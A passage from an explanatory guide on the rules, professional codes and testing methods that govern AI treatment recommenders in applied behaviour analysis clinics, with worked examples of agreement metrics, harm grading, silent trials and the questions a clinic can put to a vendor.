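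The vendor's answer should also name the version of the guidance it relied on, because the FDA can change its interpretation of the law quickly. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, recounts complaints, including from the current chair of the Senate's health committee, that the 2022 version imposed conditions with no basis in the statute. Another firm's summary, Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), calls the January changes incremental. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, consider them more than minor and find it unusual that the FDA made them without asking for public comment.

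### The federal rule on discrimination

Most American clinics also have to follow 45 CFR 92.210, a federal regulation called *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*. It implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in any health programme that receives federal money (Department of Health and Human Services [HHS], 2026). An ABA clinic that takes Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, therefore has to comply. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Patients gain protections against discrimination telehealth and AI*, Section 1557 also covers health insurers, which matters if an insurer's software recommends how many hours of therapy a child should get.

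The regulation prohibits a clinic from discriminating through its use of a decision support tool. The clinic must also make reasonable, ongoing efforts to find out which of its tools use inputs that measure a protected characteristic. For each of those tools, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

Nearly every ABA recommender will fall under the second duty. The software that Kohli and colleagues tested uses a child's age and gender, along with assessment scores that arguably measure disability. A clinic could start by asking the vendor for a list of inputs. If the clinic already calculates coverage for each group of clients, a large gap between groups would indicate a risk that it must try to reduce. The regulation doesn't specify how an analyst should check an individual child's recommendation.

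The rule remains in force, although related law has changed. LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination* (2026) reports that a federal court struck down the parts of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity, and that HHS announced in June that it would not enforce them. The court's decision did not concern decision support tools. *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), in the official online code (eCFR), still contains the wider set of rules after the code's health and welfare title was amended in July 2026.

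KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a more recent rule change that could matter more. Under Title VI, the older civil rights law on race, colour and national origin, HHS has stopped using disparate impact, the doctrine that lets a regulator object to a neutral practice because it harms one group more than another. Biased software usually does harm in this way, without anyone intending it. The wording of 92.210 is separate, and the protections for age and disability come from other statutes, but it is unclear how vigorously HHS will now pursue a recommender that unintentionally serves one racial group worse.

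### Illinois on therapy, California on insurers

In August 2025 Illinois passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which requires human review of AI recommendations more directly than any federal rule does. Licensed professionals may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, detect emotions or mental states, or generate recommendations or treatment plans without their review and approval. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

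Whether the law applies to behaviour analysts is uncertain. Its list of professionals includes psychologists, social workers, counsellors and music therapists but omits behaviour analysts, whom Illinois licenses under a separate act. But the list also covers any other professional, except a physician, whom the state authorises to provide therapy or psychotherapy. The act defines those services as ones that diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or *behavioural* health, and ABA easily fits that description. However, licensing laws for behaviour analysts usually exclude psychotherapy from their scope of practice, and legislators could have named behaviour analysts as they did music therapists.

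An Illinois clinic would be prudent to assume the law applies. This would change little for recommendations that an analyst approves before anyone acts on them. It could rule out the lightest level of checking, in which the software switches between two approved rewards and someone checks a sample of the results later. The clinic could argue that the analyst approved both rewards in advance, but she wouldn't have approved each switch. Using a camera to estimate whether a child without speech is distressed would be an even greater legal risk, because the ban on using AI to detect emotions has no exception for outputs that a professional reviews.

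California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows health insurers to use software when they decide whether treatment is medically necessary, but the software may not itself deny, delay or modify care on those grounds. A physician or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues must make that decision, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. Insurers can't base their decisions only on data about groups of patients. They must also review the software's performance periodically and let state regulators inspect the software.

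If an insurer's model proposes cutting a Californian child's therapy from 25 hours a week to 15, a qualified person must consider that child's case before the insurer refuses the other ten hours. The law doesn't require this review if the clinic's own recommender suggests 15 hours and the analyst simply requests 15, because the insurer then has nothing to deny. State insurance law also generally doesn't cover self-funded employer plans, in which the employer pays the claims itself.

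### Human oversight in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, expect most clinical AI to fall into that class, including software that supports treatment decisions. Such software usually qualifies because medical device law generally requires an outside assessment before software that informs treatment can be sold, and AI that needs this assessment is high-risk. An ABA recommender in a school might also qualify through the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, which includes AI that evaluates what students have learned in order to steer their learning.

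Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The design must also help these people stay aware of automation bias. This last requirement is modest, since a tired analyst who knows about automation bias may still accept the next suggestion.

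Article 26 applies to deployers, the hospitals and clinics that use the system. They must follow its instructions, monitor it and keep its logs. They must also assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (quoted in Dennstädt et al.). A clinic fails the training requirement if it gives the job to a junior analyst who has never used the software, and arguably fails the support requirement if it gives her no time to do it. The fine for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

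None of these high-risk duties applies yet. When Dennstädt and colleagues published their advice in June 2026, the duties were due to start that August. Their paper cited a survey in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready. The EU then postponed the duties through its Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, according to a National Law Review report that month. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, such as those in education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products like medical devices. Articles written before July still give the old date. In the meantime, the Medical Device Regulation already covers the safety and performance of software that counts as a device.

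When software identifies a person remotely from biometric data such as a face, the EU AI Act normally requires two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act has no similar rule for treatment decisions, so a clinic that wants two clinicians to read every change to a plan for treating a patient's head-banging has to make that rule itself.

### The certification board's Ethics Code

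The Behavior Analyst Certification Board, a private body, certifies behaviour analysts and registers technicians, and each group has its own code. The board's 2020 *Ethics Code for Behavior Analysts* has no section on AI, but it still applies when analysts use AI because it covers all their clinical work, whatever tools they use. The *Practice Parameters for Artificial Intelligence Use in Applied Behavior Analysis* note that analysts must still prevent harm, use evidence-based practices and document the most effective individualised recommendations.

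If an analyst approves the boy's move to two pictures without looking at his prompt record, she has changed his treatment without properly using his data. She would have a hard time defending that, whether the idea came from software, a colleague or a textbook. The board can suspend or revoke her certificate, and if her job depends on it, that threat may be more serious than a fine her employer would pay.

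The Code has less effect on the people who choose and build the software. The board can't discipline a vendor or an uncertified clinic owner, even if the owner bought the recommender and set a quota of 100 approvals a day. The board also relies largely on complaints, and one is unlikely when a child loses some weeks because a teaching step was introduced too early.

### Two sets of guidelines for ABA

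The Council of Autism Service Providers (CASP) produced the *Practice Parameters* through a working group on AI. The group's three project leaders came from an ABA company, a state association of behaviour analysts and a consultancy, and most of the other contributors worked for companies that provide ABA. These people know how clinics operate, but their employers stand to gain if software saves clinicians' time. CASP presents the document as information and disclaims liability for any results of following it.

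Under the *Practice Parameters*, before an organisation uses software to help set a child's therapy hours, it should understand how the software arrives at a figure and what information it uses. The clinician must then make sure the result reflects an individual decision about that child and follows generally accepted standards of care. When AI helps draft a session note, she should confirm that the note describes the actual session and contains no text carried over from elsewhere, and she should disclose that AI contributed to it. A behaviour analyst must also train the people she supervises and tell them which uses of AI are acceptable.

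AIC-ABA dates from March 2024. Of its five steering committee members, two work at universities, one at an ABA provider, one as a consultant and one at CentralReach, which sells software to ABA clinics. The group discloses that it used language models to help with summaries and suggestions for its guidelines and that members reviewed every section. It says it has no authority over organisations or behaviour analysts. The agreement between the two sets of guidelines is also weaker evidence than it looks, because David Cox, one of CASP's project editors, was an external reviewer for AIC-ABA.

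Under AIC-ABA's guidelines, a behaviour analyst should review, revise and take responsibility for her own outputs and those of her supervisees and trainees. She should verify data quality, assess the client's progress, check for bias and apply her own judgement. She should also ask the developer for a model card, a short report on how the model was built and how well it performs for different groups. The guidelines call for competence in AI but note that behaviour analysis has no established benchmarks for it, so an analyst can't easily show that she meets this requirement.

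Neither document is enforceable on its own, but either can gain some force if an employer writes it into its policies or an insurer writes it into a contract. Kansas's licensing board for behavioural professions hosts copies of both on its website, which doesn't make them law but may lead clinicians there to take them more seriously.

### What insurers will pay for

Clinics' contracts with insurers require them to follow the insurers' policies, and an insurer can refuse to pay for a service that doesn't meet its terms. The *Practice Parameters* report that most payers' ABA policies did not mention AI at the time of writing. CASP warns clinics not to assume that AI is therefore allowed, or that an insurer will accept AI in ABA because it already pays for AI in radiology.

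General wording in a payer's policy can still affect how a recommender is used. A 2023 policy from Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Oklahoma requires somebody to complete a treatment plan, in wording broad enough to allow a drafting tool, but Cigna's 2025 policy assigns the data analysis to the behaviour analyst. If software analyses the graphs and the analyst approves its conclusions in a few seconds, Cigna could reasonably ask whether she has done the work the clinic billed for.

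CASP advises clinics to send the payer a clear description of how they intend to use AI before billing for that use. This applies to work that the clinic bills directly, such as writing a treatment plan, and to work included in the price of another service, such as session notes. A written reply is worth keeping, because a policy that doesn't mention AI this year may do so next year. The clinic should also describe the review it actually carries out. Telling an insurer that an analyst examines every recommendation creates a new problem if the software's logs show hundreds of approvals a minute or less apart.

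### Advice for hospitals and health systems

The Joint Commission accredits hospitals and other health care organisations in the United States. In September 2025, it worked with the Coalition for Health AI, a group that includes health systems and technology companies, to issue guidance on the responsible use of AI. The guidance covers governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, risk and bias assessment, and staff training. It is voluntary and created no new accreditation requirement.

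The guidance is mainly useful at the organisational level. A hospital that follows it will know which AI tools it has, who is responsible for each one and where staff should report a problem. Small ABA clinics often have none of this in place, and they could adopt the structure without setting up a hospital's committees. But the guidance leaves each organisation to decide how clinicians should check individual recommendations.

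### How good a review has to be

| Rule or advice | Who must follow it | What it demands of review | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device exemption | Software makers | The clinician can examine the basis for a recommendation | In force; the FDA revised its nonbinding guidance in January |
| 45 CFR 92.210 | Providers and insurers with federal health funding | Reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination | In force; enforcement on race uncertain |
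| Illinois therapy law | Licensed therapists, and possibly behaviour analysts | Review and approval of recommendations and plans | In force |
| California SB 1120 | State-regulated health insurers | A competent licensed professional decides on medical necessity | In force |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Makers and deployers of high-risk AI | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 |
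| Ethics Code | Certified behaviour analysts | General duties of care, with no section on AI | In force |
| Payers' policies | Clinics under contract | Varies; most did not mention AI when CASP wrote | Check each policy |
| *Practice Parameters* | Nobody | Individualised decisions and accurate records | Voluntary |
| AIC-ABA guidelines | Nobody | Review and modification of outputs | Voluntary |
| Joint Commission guidance | Nobody | Left to each organisation | Voluntary |

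Two analysts could meet every requirement in this table and still protect children to very different degrees. In the imaginary clinic, 60 of the 1,000 recommendations each month are wrong. Suppose one analyst catches 48 of them and lets 12 through, while another with the same training and authority catches 6 and lets 54 through. Both have reviewed and approved every recommendation that reached a child, and no document in the table sets a minimum catch rate.

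The table doesn't set a minimum amount of time or work either. An analyst who spent ten seconds on each of the 1,000 recommendations could finish in under three hours. A law that requires "review and approval" doesn't specify whether she must open the graph, read the prompt record or speak to the technician. It also doesn't limit how many correct recommendations she may reject, so an analyst who rejected everything would catch all 60 errors but leave the other 940 recommendations unused.

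Lawmakers have some reason to avoid setting a single number. A standard that suits a scan would make little sense for a choice of reward, and requiring ten minutes of review for every recommendation would take time away from the dangerous ones. It is also difficult to measure what share of wrong recommendations an analyst catches, because someone has to know which ones were wrong, and the analyst's own approvals don't show this.

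Utah's prescription pilots come closest to a numerical standard, because the state requires Legion Health's system to agree with physicians at set rates. But those rates measure the software and assume that the physicians review its work carefully. A physician who approved every renewal without reading it would produce an agreement rate of 100%.

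## Testing a recommender before it affects care

Most of the rules that bind a clinic set no minimum accuracy for recommenders, so the clinic usually has to ask for evidence that one is safe enough to use. Testing normally starts with records of past cases, which are cheap to use and put nobody at risk. Experts can then grade the software's suggestions by how much harm the wrong ones would do. The next step is a *silent trial*, in which the software runs on current clients but nobody treating them sees its output. After that, clinicians can act on its suggestions in a closely supervised pilot. Finally, a randomised trial can compare clients whose clinicians have the software with clients whose clinicians don't. Most of the evidence on ABA recommenders comes from past records and expert ratings.

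### Matching what clinicians did

In a test on past records, researchers hide the clinicians' decisions from the software and count how often its recommendations match them. Kohli and colleagues did this for their 29 children and reported average accuracy of 81% to 84%.

Kohli and colleagues also measured how well collaborative filtering ranked its suggestions. Precision at five, the share of the top five suggestions that appear in the therapist's plan, was 0.85 for specific targets. Normalised discounted cumulative gain, which gives more credit to matches near the top of the list, was 0.81. It divides the credit for a match in position *i* by log₂(*i* + 1), so a match in first place counts in full and one in third place counts half, and then divides the total by the score of a perfect ranking. They tried lists of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20 suggestions and chose five because it gave the best results,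 so the reported scores are probably a little high.

Collaborative filtering matched the therapists on 82% of targets, almost as well as the similar-children method. But over six months, the children mastered 90% of the targets that the similar-children method recommended and 58% of those that collaborative filtering recommended. A clinic that saw only the agreement figures would have had little reason to prefer either method. The 90% figure doesn't show that the software helps, because parents followed the therapists' plans, not the software's.

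Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized-ABA*, trained a language model on one provider's records to write treatment plans. For behaviour programmes, it reached an F1 score of 0.671. F1 combines precision, the share of the software's suggestions that were in the clinician's plan, with recall, the share of the clinician's plan that the software found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

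If precision and recall were about equal, roughly a third of the programmes the recommender suggested weren't in the clinician's plan, and it missed roughly a third of those that were. The score doesn't show whether the missed programmes included one for a child who bites himself.

### A closer look at therapy hours

Maharjan, Garikipati and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning determination of applied behavioral analysis treatment plan type*, tackled a decision with more at stake. They used intake forms from 359 patients of the ABA provider Forta to predict whether each patient was on comprehensive treatment (more than 20 hours a week) or focused treatment (typically 10 to 20). They trained the model on 288 patients and tested it on the other 71. The rates they report work out to these counts:

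| | Software chose comprehensive | Software chose focused |
|---|---|---|
| Patient was on comprehensive | 15 | 4 |
| Patient was on focused | 10 | 42 |

The software matched the real plan for 57 of the 71 patients (80%), only modestly better than the 73% it would have scored by recommending focused treatment for everyone. It identified 15 of the 19 patients whose real plan was comprehensive treatment, a sensitivity of 79%. Ten of its 25 suggestions of comprehensive treatment contradicted the clinician, giving a positive predictive value of 60%.

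The main result was an area under the curve (AUROC) of 0.895. This is the chance that the software scores a randomly chosen comprehensive patient higher than a randomly chosen focused one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A simpler model based on the certification board's treatment guidelines scored 0.767. The test included so few patients that the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.811 to 0.962 and 0.629 to 0.891), so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

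Ten of the 14 mismatches would have given patients more hours, and Maharjan and colleagues argue that those patients would still have benefited. That may be true, but they also describe how long hours burden families. The other four mismatches are more worrying because they would have cut hours for about one in five patients on comprehensive treatment, an error that may go unnoticed for months.

This test treated as correct the hours that a behaviour analyst had prescribed and an insurer had authorised. If insurers had been cutting the requested hours, the software would have learned to recommend the reduced hours. Hours of past ABA were also among the three inputs that influenced it most, so it might recommend too little therapy for a child who had received too little before.

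An even more troubling flaw is in the aggression score, which Maharjan and colleagues calculated by multiplying three numbers: whether the patient is aggressive (0 or 1), how often (0 to 3) and how severely (1 to 3). "Less often than weekly" counts as 0, so a boy who seriously injures somebody once a month scores 1 × 0 × 3 = 0, the same as a boy who has never hit anyone. A recommender can easily achieve respectable accuracy despite a flaw like this, but a behaviour analyst who read the list of inputs might spot it quickly.

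Agreement with clinicians is worth measuring, because software whose recommendations constantly differ from theirs is probably broken. But agreement doesn't prove that a recommendation is right, and an overall agreement rate gives a mistake that results in a dull reward the same weight as one that results in a head injury.

### Judging a treatment policy from past outcomes

Testing whether software agrees with clinicians can't show that it would do better than they do. Some researchers have therefore used patients' past outcomes to estimate what would have happened if clinicians had followed the software. The best-known attempt is Komorowski, Celi and colleagues' *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (2018). Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. The "AI Clinician" used reinforcement learning to recommend, every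 four hours, doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues trained it on about 17,000 intensive care admissions and tested it on about 79,000 others. Patients died least often when the doses they received were close to those the software recommended.

This looks like strong evidence, but doctors treat sicker patients differently. Suppose that 2,000 patients with sepsis received either a high or a low dose of a drug, with these invented results:

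| | Deaths on high dose | Deaths on low dose |
|---|---|---|
| Severe sepsis | 320 of 800 (40%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Milder sepsis | 10 of 200 (5%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| All patients | 330 of 1,000 (33%) | 180 of 1,000 (18%) |

The high dose saves lives in both groups. It looks deadly overall only because doctors gave it mostly to the patients most likely to die. Software that compared the totals would recommend the low dose for everyone, and anyone who checked that policy against the same totals would conclude that it worked.

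The AI Clinician used dozens of measurements to compare patients in similar condition, but this works only if the records contain the information the doctors acted on. A doctor may raise a dose because the patient looks grey, or hold back because the family has asked for comfort care, and the records may not include either reason.

*Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman et al., 2019) advises readers to ask whether the software had access to every variable that influenced the clinicians, and how big the "big data" really was. One common evaluation method relies on patients whose doctors happened to do what the software would have done. If each decision has an even chance of matching and a patient needs ten decisions, all ten will match for one patient in 1,024, so 17,000 admissions would leave only about 17 to evaluate. Other methods use more of the records but depend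 on a model of how patients respond to treatment, which may itself be wrong.

ABA records have the same weakness. Behaviour analysts tend to prescribe more hours to children with greater needs, who may also learn more slowly. A recommender trained on those records could predict that longer hours slow children's progress, and a test on the same records might seem to confirm it.

### Expert ratings, with errors graded by severity

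Experts can judge a suggestion directly, without treating one therapist's plan as the right answer. Their findings depend heavily on what they are asked to rate. In a blind comparison by Kumar and colleagues, behaviour analysts preferred the AI-written plan 65% of the time. Peck and colleagues (2025) reported that behaviour analysts also preferred ChatGPT's answers to ABA questions over clinicians' answers.

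A preference for the software's plans can't establish that they are safe, because the win rate doesn't measure how bad the losses are. In 100 pairs of plans, the software's version might be clearer and more complete 95 times, but in the other five tell staff to ignore a child's head-banging that is caused by toothache. The software would win 95% of the comparisons even though five children could be hurt.

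A recommendation can also score well for quality and still be wrong for the person it is meant to help. *Enhancing IEP Goal Development for Preschoolers with Autism* (2024) describes a study that randomly assigned 30 special education teachers to write goals for autistic preschoolers with or without ChatGPT. The teachers who used ChatGPT wrote significantly better goals. More of their goals concerned communication, social, motor and self-care skills, while the other teachers wrote more about behaviour and the skills that prepare children for school. The study didn't follow the children to find out whether the goals suited them.

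A safety rating needs a rule that stops good answers from cancelling out a dangerous one. Brown, Muscat and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of the safety, empathy and utility of a large language model*, used such a rule to test Hazel, a chatbot for parents of autistic children. They scored its answers to 400 parents' questions from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, but any answer with a red flag, such as harmful advice or a missed crisis, failed with a score of zero. They report an average safety score of 4.78. However, the paper's authors rated the answers themselves, and each conversation included only one question.

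Brown and colleagues also gave Hazel 75 questions that contained signs of abuse, self-harm or other safeguarding concerns, and it caught all of them. However, another language model had written these questions and made the concerns clear, whereas a worried parent might only hint at one. Also, when a test finds no failures in *n* cases, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, which is 4% here.

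The most careful grading of harm so far comes from general medicine. *First, Do NOHARM* (Wu et al., 2025) used 100 real cases in which primary care doctors had asked specialists for advice. Experts rated 4,249 possible actions across these cases, with three ratings for each action. Because the list also included actions a good adviser would recommend, the researchers could count errors of omission, where a model leaves out something the patient needs.

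Among 31 language models tested, the worst gave advice that could cause severe harm in about 22% of cases. Omissions made up 77% of the errors. The best models were safer than generalist physicians, so care without the software also carries risk. Safety correlated only moderately with scores on other AI and medical benchmarks (0.61 to 0.64), so those scores account for about 40% of the variation in safety between models. Developers have since released stronger models, so the exact rates may be out of date. The high share of omissions still matters for test design, because a rater who reads only what the software wrote may not notice what it left out.

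A clinic or vendor could build a small ABA version. One case might describe a boy who began banging his head two weeks ago and keeps touching his jaw. Before seeing any output, experts would list what a good plan must contain, starting with a medical or dental check. If the model's plan teaches him to ask for a break but doesn't mention his jaw, that omission is a serious error, even if everything in the plan is sound. Two behaviour analysts should grade each case separately, without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote the plan. The clinic should then set a limit for each grade of harm rather than use an average, in which fifty good reward schedules could offset one injury.

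### Silent trials

Past records and written cases are tidier than a working clinic. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicted kidney obstruction in infants from ultrasound scans. It had an AUROC of 0.90 in earlier testing. When the researchers ran it silently on new patients, without letting it affect their treatment, its AUROC fell to 0.50, no better than chance. They found that the patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the format of the images had changed. After corrections, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

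A silent trial in ABA would test the software on the records technicians actually produce, including those with blank prompts, late entries and sessions that ended early. It would also show how often the software abstains and for whom. It can't show how analysts will react to a suggestion, or whether the child would have done better if the analysts had followed it.

Montera Health Texas, an ABA company, has registered a plan for such a trial, *Treatment Planning for ABA Employing Auxiliary Tools V2+ (TREAAT2+)*. Under the plan, an upgraded version of the model that Maharjan and colleagues tested will suggest therapy hours in steps of ten. For six months, the company will compare the model's suggestions with what behaviour analysts prescribe and check its performance in different demographic groups. When the entry was last updated, in November 2024, the company had not begun recruiting and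 expected the study to run from July 2025 to June 2027.

The target is a Cohen's kappa above 0.6. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

In the earlier test on 71 patients, observed agreement was 0.80. Chance agreement would have been 0.57, because most patients were on focused treatment and the software usually recommended it. Kappa was (0.80 − 0.57) ÷ (1 − 0.57), which is about 0.54. The older model would have missed the new target, even though its makers call its AUROC excellent.

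Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it still measures only agreement with clinicians. In its simplest form, it also treats every disagreement alike, so suggesting 10 hours for a child who was prescribed 40 counts the same as suggesting 30. A clinic would learn more by asking a senior analyst to judge each disagreement without telling her which choice was the software's. She should also judge a sample of cases where the two agreed, in case both were wrong, and a sample where the software suggested nothing.

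The trial has to be large enough to catch rare errors. In the imaginary clinic, 10 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong in a way that could cause serious harm. A silent trial of 100 recommendations would have a 37% chance of including none of these errors (0.99¹⁰⁰). With 300 recommendations, the chance falls to 5%. If serious errors cluster in self-injury plans, the trial needs hundreds of those plans, and a small clinic would have to pool its results with other clinics.

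Silent testing also has an ethical limit. If the software detects that a child's head-banging has doubled and his analyst hasn't noticed, somebody has to tell her. The clinic should name a person outside the child's treatment team who can see urgent output and alert the team, and should record each alert.

### Supervised pilots

In a supervised pilot, analysts see the suggestions and may act on them, while someone reviews every case. Utah's prescription programmes began this way. A pilot can show whether analysts understand the display, how long a proper check takes and whether technicians can carry out the changes. It may also reveal harms missing from the records, such as a boy starting to cry when he sees the tablet.

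Agreement rates mean less during the pilot because an analyst who has seen the recommendation "Move to two pictures" no longer decides independently. A high approval rate may reflect her trust in the software more than its accuracy. For comparison, the clinic can continue some silent cases, in which analysts decide without seeing the recommendation.

Improvements in a pilot are also hard to interpret. *Artificial intelligence-supported therapeutic interventions for autism spectrum disorder*, a review by Kuca, Stencel and colleagues (2026), includes a classroom study by Deng and colleagues (2022). An app took readings from a watch, a skin sensor and the room, and recommended adjustments to the child's activity or surroundings. The autistic children had one 30-minute session without the app and two with it. Their ratings for attention and stress improved significantly when the app was in use.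 But if the session without the app came first, as the order in which the sessions are listed suggests, the children may have improved because they had settled in. The comparison group were typically developing children, so it couldn't show how autistic children would have fared over the same sessions without the app.

### Randomised trials of treatment recommendations

A randomised trial deals with this problem by letting chance decide who gets the software. Some of the best examples come from psychological therapy. *Stratified Care vs Stepped Care for Depression* (Delgadillo, Ali and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial with 951 patients in four English therapy services. Patients there normally begin with guided self-help and move on to intensive therapy if that doesn't work. The researchers randomly assigned 30 clinicians to this approach or to using software that recommended which patients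 should go straight to intensive therapy.

In the software group, 52.3% of patients had a reliable and clinically significant improvement in depression, compared with 45.1% in the usual group. That is about one more improved patient for every 14 treated. The software group also cost about £105 more per patient, because more of them received intensive therapy. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from giving more therapy rather than from choosing the right people for it. A third group, with the same share of patients chosen at random to go straight to intensive therapy, would have separated the two explanations.

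Lutz, Deisenhofer and colleagues (2022) at the University of Trier tested software that recommends a treatment strategy and warns the therapist when a patient is falling behind. Their trial, reported in *Prospective Evaluation of a Clinical Decision Support System in Psychological Therapy*, had 538 patients. When therapists followed the recommended strategy in the first ten sessions, patients did better by about 0.3 standard deviations, a small effect. But therapists weren't randomly assigned to follow the advice, so they may have followed it with patients for whom it obviously made sense and who might have improved anyway. The therapists' attitude to the system also affected the results, so the benefit of a good recommendation depended on the therapist's willingness to use it.

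Penda Health's study in Nairobi was much larger. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had a tool called AI Consult and others did not. Penda built the tool on an OpenAI model and ran the study with OpenAI. AI Consult reads the clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, depending on whether it finds a possible mistake. Independent physicians rated a sample of the visits, in which clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

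The benefit was less clear in patients' own reports. About a week later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover regardless of the care they get, so even a useful tool might not have a large effect on this measure. The physicians also judged each visit from its notes, so if the tool prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, the care could have looked better than it was. The study is good evidence that AI Consult reduced recorded errors, but weak evidence that it improved patients' health.

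### Studies of autistic clients' outcomes

Evidence from autism services is much more limited. Kuca and colleagues searched for studies up to December 2025 in which AI was a central part of an intervention for autistic people, and found 14. The median sample was 13 people and the median treatment lasted seven hours. None of the studies included adults. The review excluded software that analyses data without adapting the session as it happens, which rules out many of the recommenders an ABA clinic might buy.

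Several recent studies did measure what happened to clients:

- Atturu, Naraganti and Rao (2025), in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence–Based Platform in Administering Therapies for Children With Autism*, followed 43 children for a year while they used a platform called CognitiveBotics alongside continuing therapy. The children improved on standard assessments, but Kuca and colleagues list only five children in the comparison group. Young children learn a good deal in a year anyway, and one of the three authors works for the company.
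- In another study in the same review, by Aydemir and colleagues (2025), parents ran exercise sessions that ChatGPT had recommended for their autistic children. The 13 young people in this group went from 6.69 to 34 on a measure of weekly exercise, a significantly better result than that of the comparison group. Since the measure counts exercise, doing the prescribed sessions would itself raise the score.
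- A trial on Behaviorist Book Club's *Service Delivery* page compared standard care with standard care plus IMPUTE ADT-1, an ABA-based app that adapts to the child's progress. It used change in a standard autism assessment over 12 weeks as its main outcome. This is a better design, but it tests the whole app, including the extra practice, and can't isolate the quality of the app's choices.

None of these studies tested whether children do better when a behaviour analyst receives recommendations about their ABA programmes. A trial of Acuity, an addition to the Motivity data-collection software, comes closer. Syfrah (2024), which republishes trial registrations, lists a planned enrolment of 102 behaviour analysts and technicians. The trial's outcomes include the number of tries and days that clients need to master a target, and how quickly staff correct a programme that is off schedule. Five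 of the eight main outcomes concern whether staff use the tool properly and like it. Both groups get Acuity, one in a basic version and the other in an enhanced version.

The trial was due to finish in July 2025. McCulloch, Motivity's chief clinical officer, advertised a paper about it by highlighting that staff kept more closely to the planned number of tries and that clinicians found the system usable. Both are worth having, but a technician can deliver exactly the planned ten tries of a programme that is wrong for the child. The later phase of the Montera Health Texas study has a similar gap, since it will measure the satisfaction, confidence and planning time of about 20 behaviour analysts but not how their clients fare.

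### What to ask a vendor for

AIC-ABA advises behaviour analysts to set out clear expectations before they enter a business relationship with an AI developer. For a recommender, a clinic could ask the vendor for the following in writing:

1. **Who was in the tests, and who was left out.** Kohli and colleagues excluded children with a history of seizures, severe intellectual disability, or visual or hearing impairments. A clinic that treats such children would be using the software on people it had never been tested on.
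2. **What counted as a right answer.** It might be one therapist's plan, the hours an insurer approved, a panel's judgement or the child's progress.
3. **The full counts, next to a simple alternative.** An accuracy of 80% means little until the clinic knows that always giving the commonest answer would score 73%.
4. **Errors graded by severity, including omissions.** The vendor should describe every serious error individually and say who graded it.
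5. **A silent trial in a similar clinic.** It should use the version on sale and the kind of records that the clinic keeps.
6. **Clients' outcomes compared with a control group.** These should include injuries, distress and families who left, as well as mastered targets.
7. **Who paid for the tests and whether anyone registered them in advance.** Registration makes it harder to drop an outcome that came out badly.
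8. **What happens when the software changes.** The vendor should say which tests it repeats after an update and how it reports incidents to its customers.
9. **Results for each subgroup, with the number of people in it.** Useful groups include age, sex, race, home language, ability to speak, intellectual disability and self-injury.

Subgroup results can change the decision to buy. Suppose 900 of the imaginary clinic's 1,000 recommendations are for children who speak and 100 are for children who don't. If 40 of the recommendations for speaking children are wrong and 20 of those for the other children are wrong, the overall error rate is 6%. But the rate is 4.4% for the children who speak and 20% for those who don't, who also can't tell anybody that something is wrong.

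How far to trust a group's result depends on how many cases the group includes. With 20 errors in 100 recommendations, the true error rate could plausibly be from 13% to 29%. Kohli and colleagues enrolled 24 boys and five girls, although their results tables list only three girls, and both numbers are too small to show whether the software works for girls. If a vendor has too few results for clients like the ones a clinic treats, the clinic can first run a silent trial with those clients, keeping the recommendations out of their treatment until it knows whether the software works for them.

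## Checking a recommended programme change against the client's own data

A recommender can pass every test and still be wrong about a particular child. ABA allows a further check because technicians measure each client so often that his own records can show whether a programme is working. Ledford, Lane and Severini (2017) explain in *Systematic Use of Visual Analysis for Assessing Outcomes in Single Case Design* that each person serves as his own control, so analysts compare his behaviour before and after a change.

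Suppose the boy in the juice programme has lost interest in juice. After five more sessions, his analyst switches the reward to bubbles and changes the picture to match. He succeeded without help on 3, 2, 2, 4 and 3 tries out of ten in the five juice sessions, and on 4, 5, 3, 6, 6, 5, 7 and 6 in the next eight sessions, with bubbles. The recommender now suggests using bubbles as the reward in his other programmes too. That makes sense only if the bubbles made a difference, and the analyst can use the 13 scores to check this.

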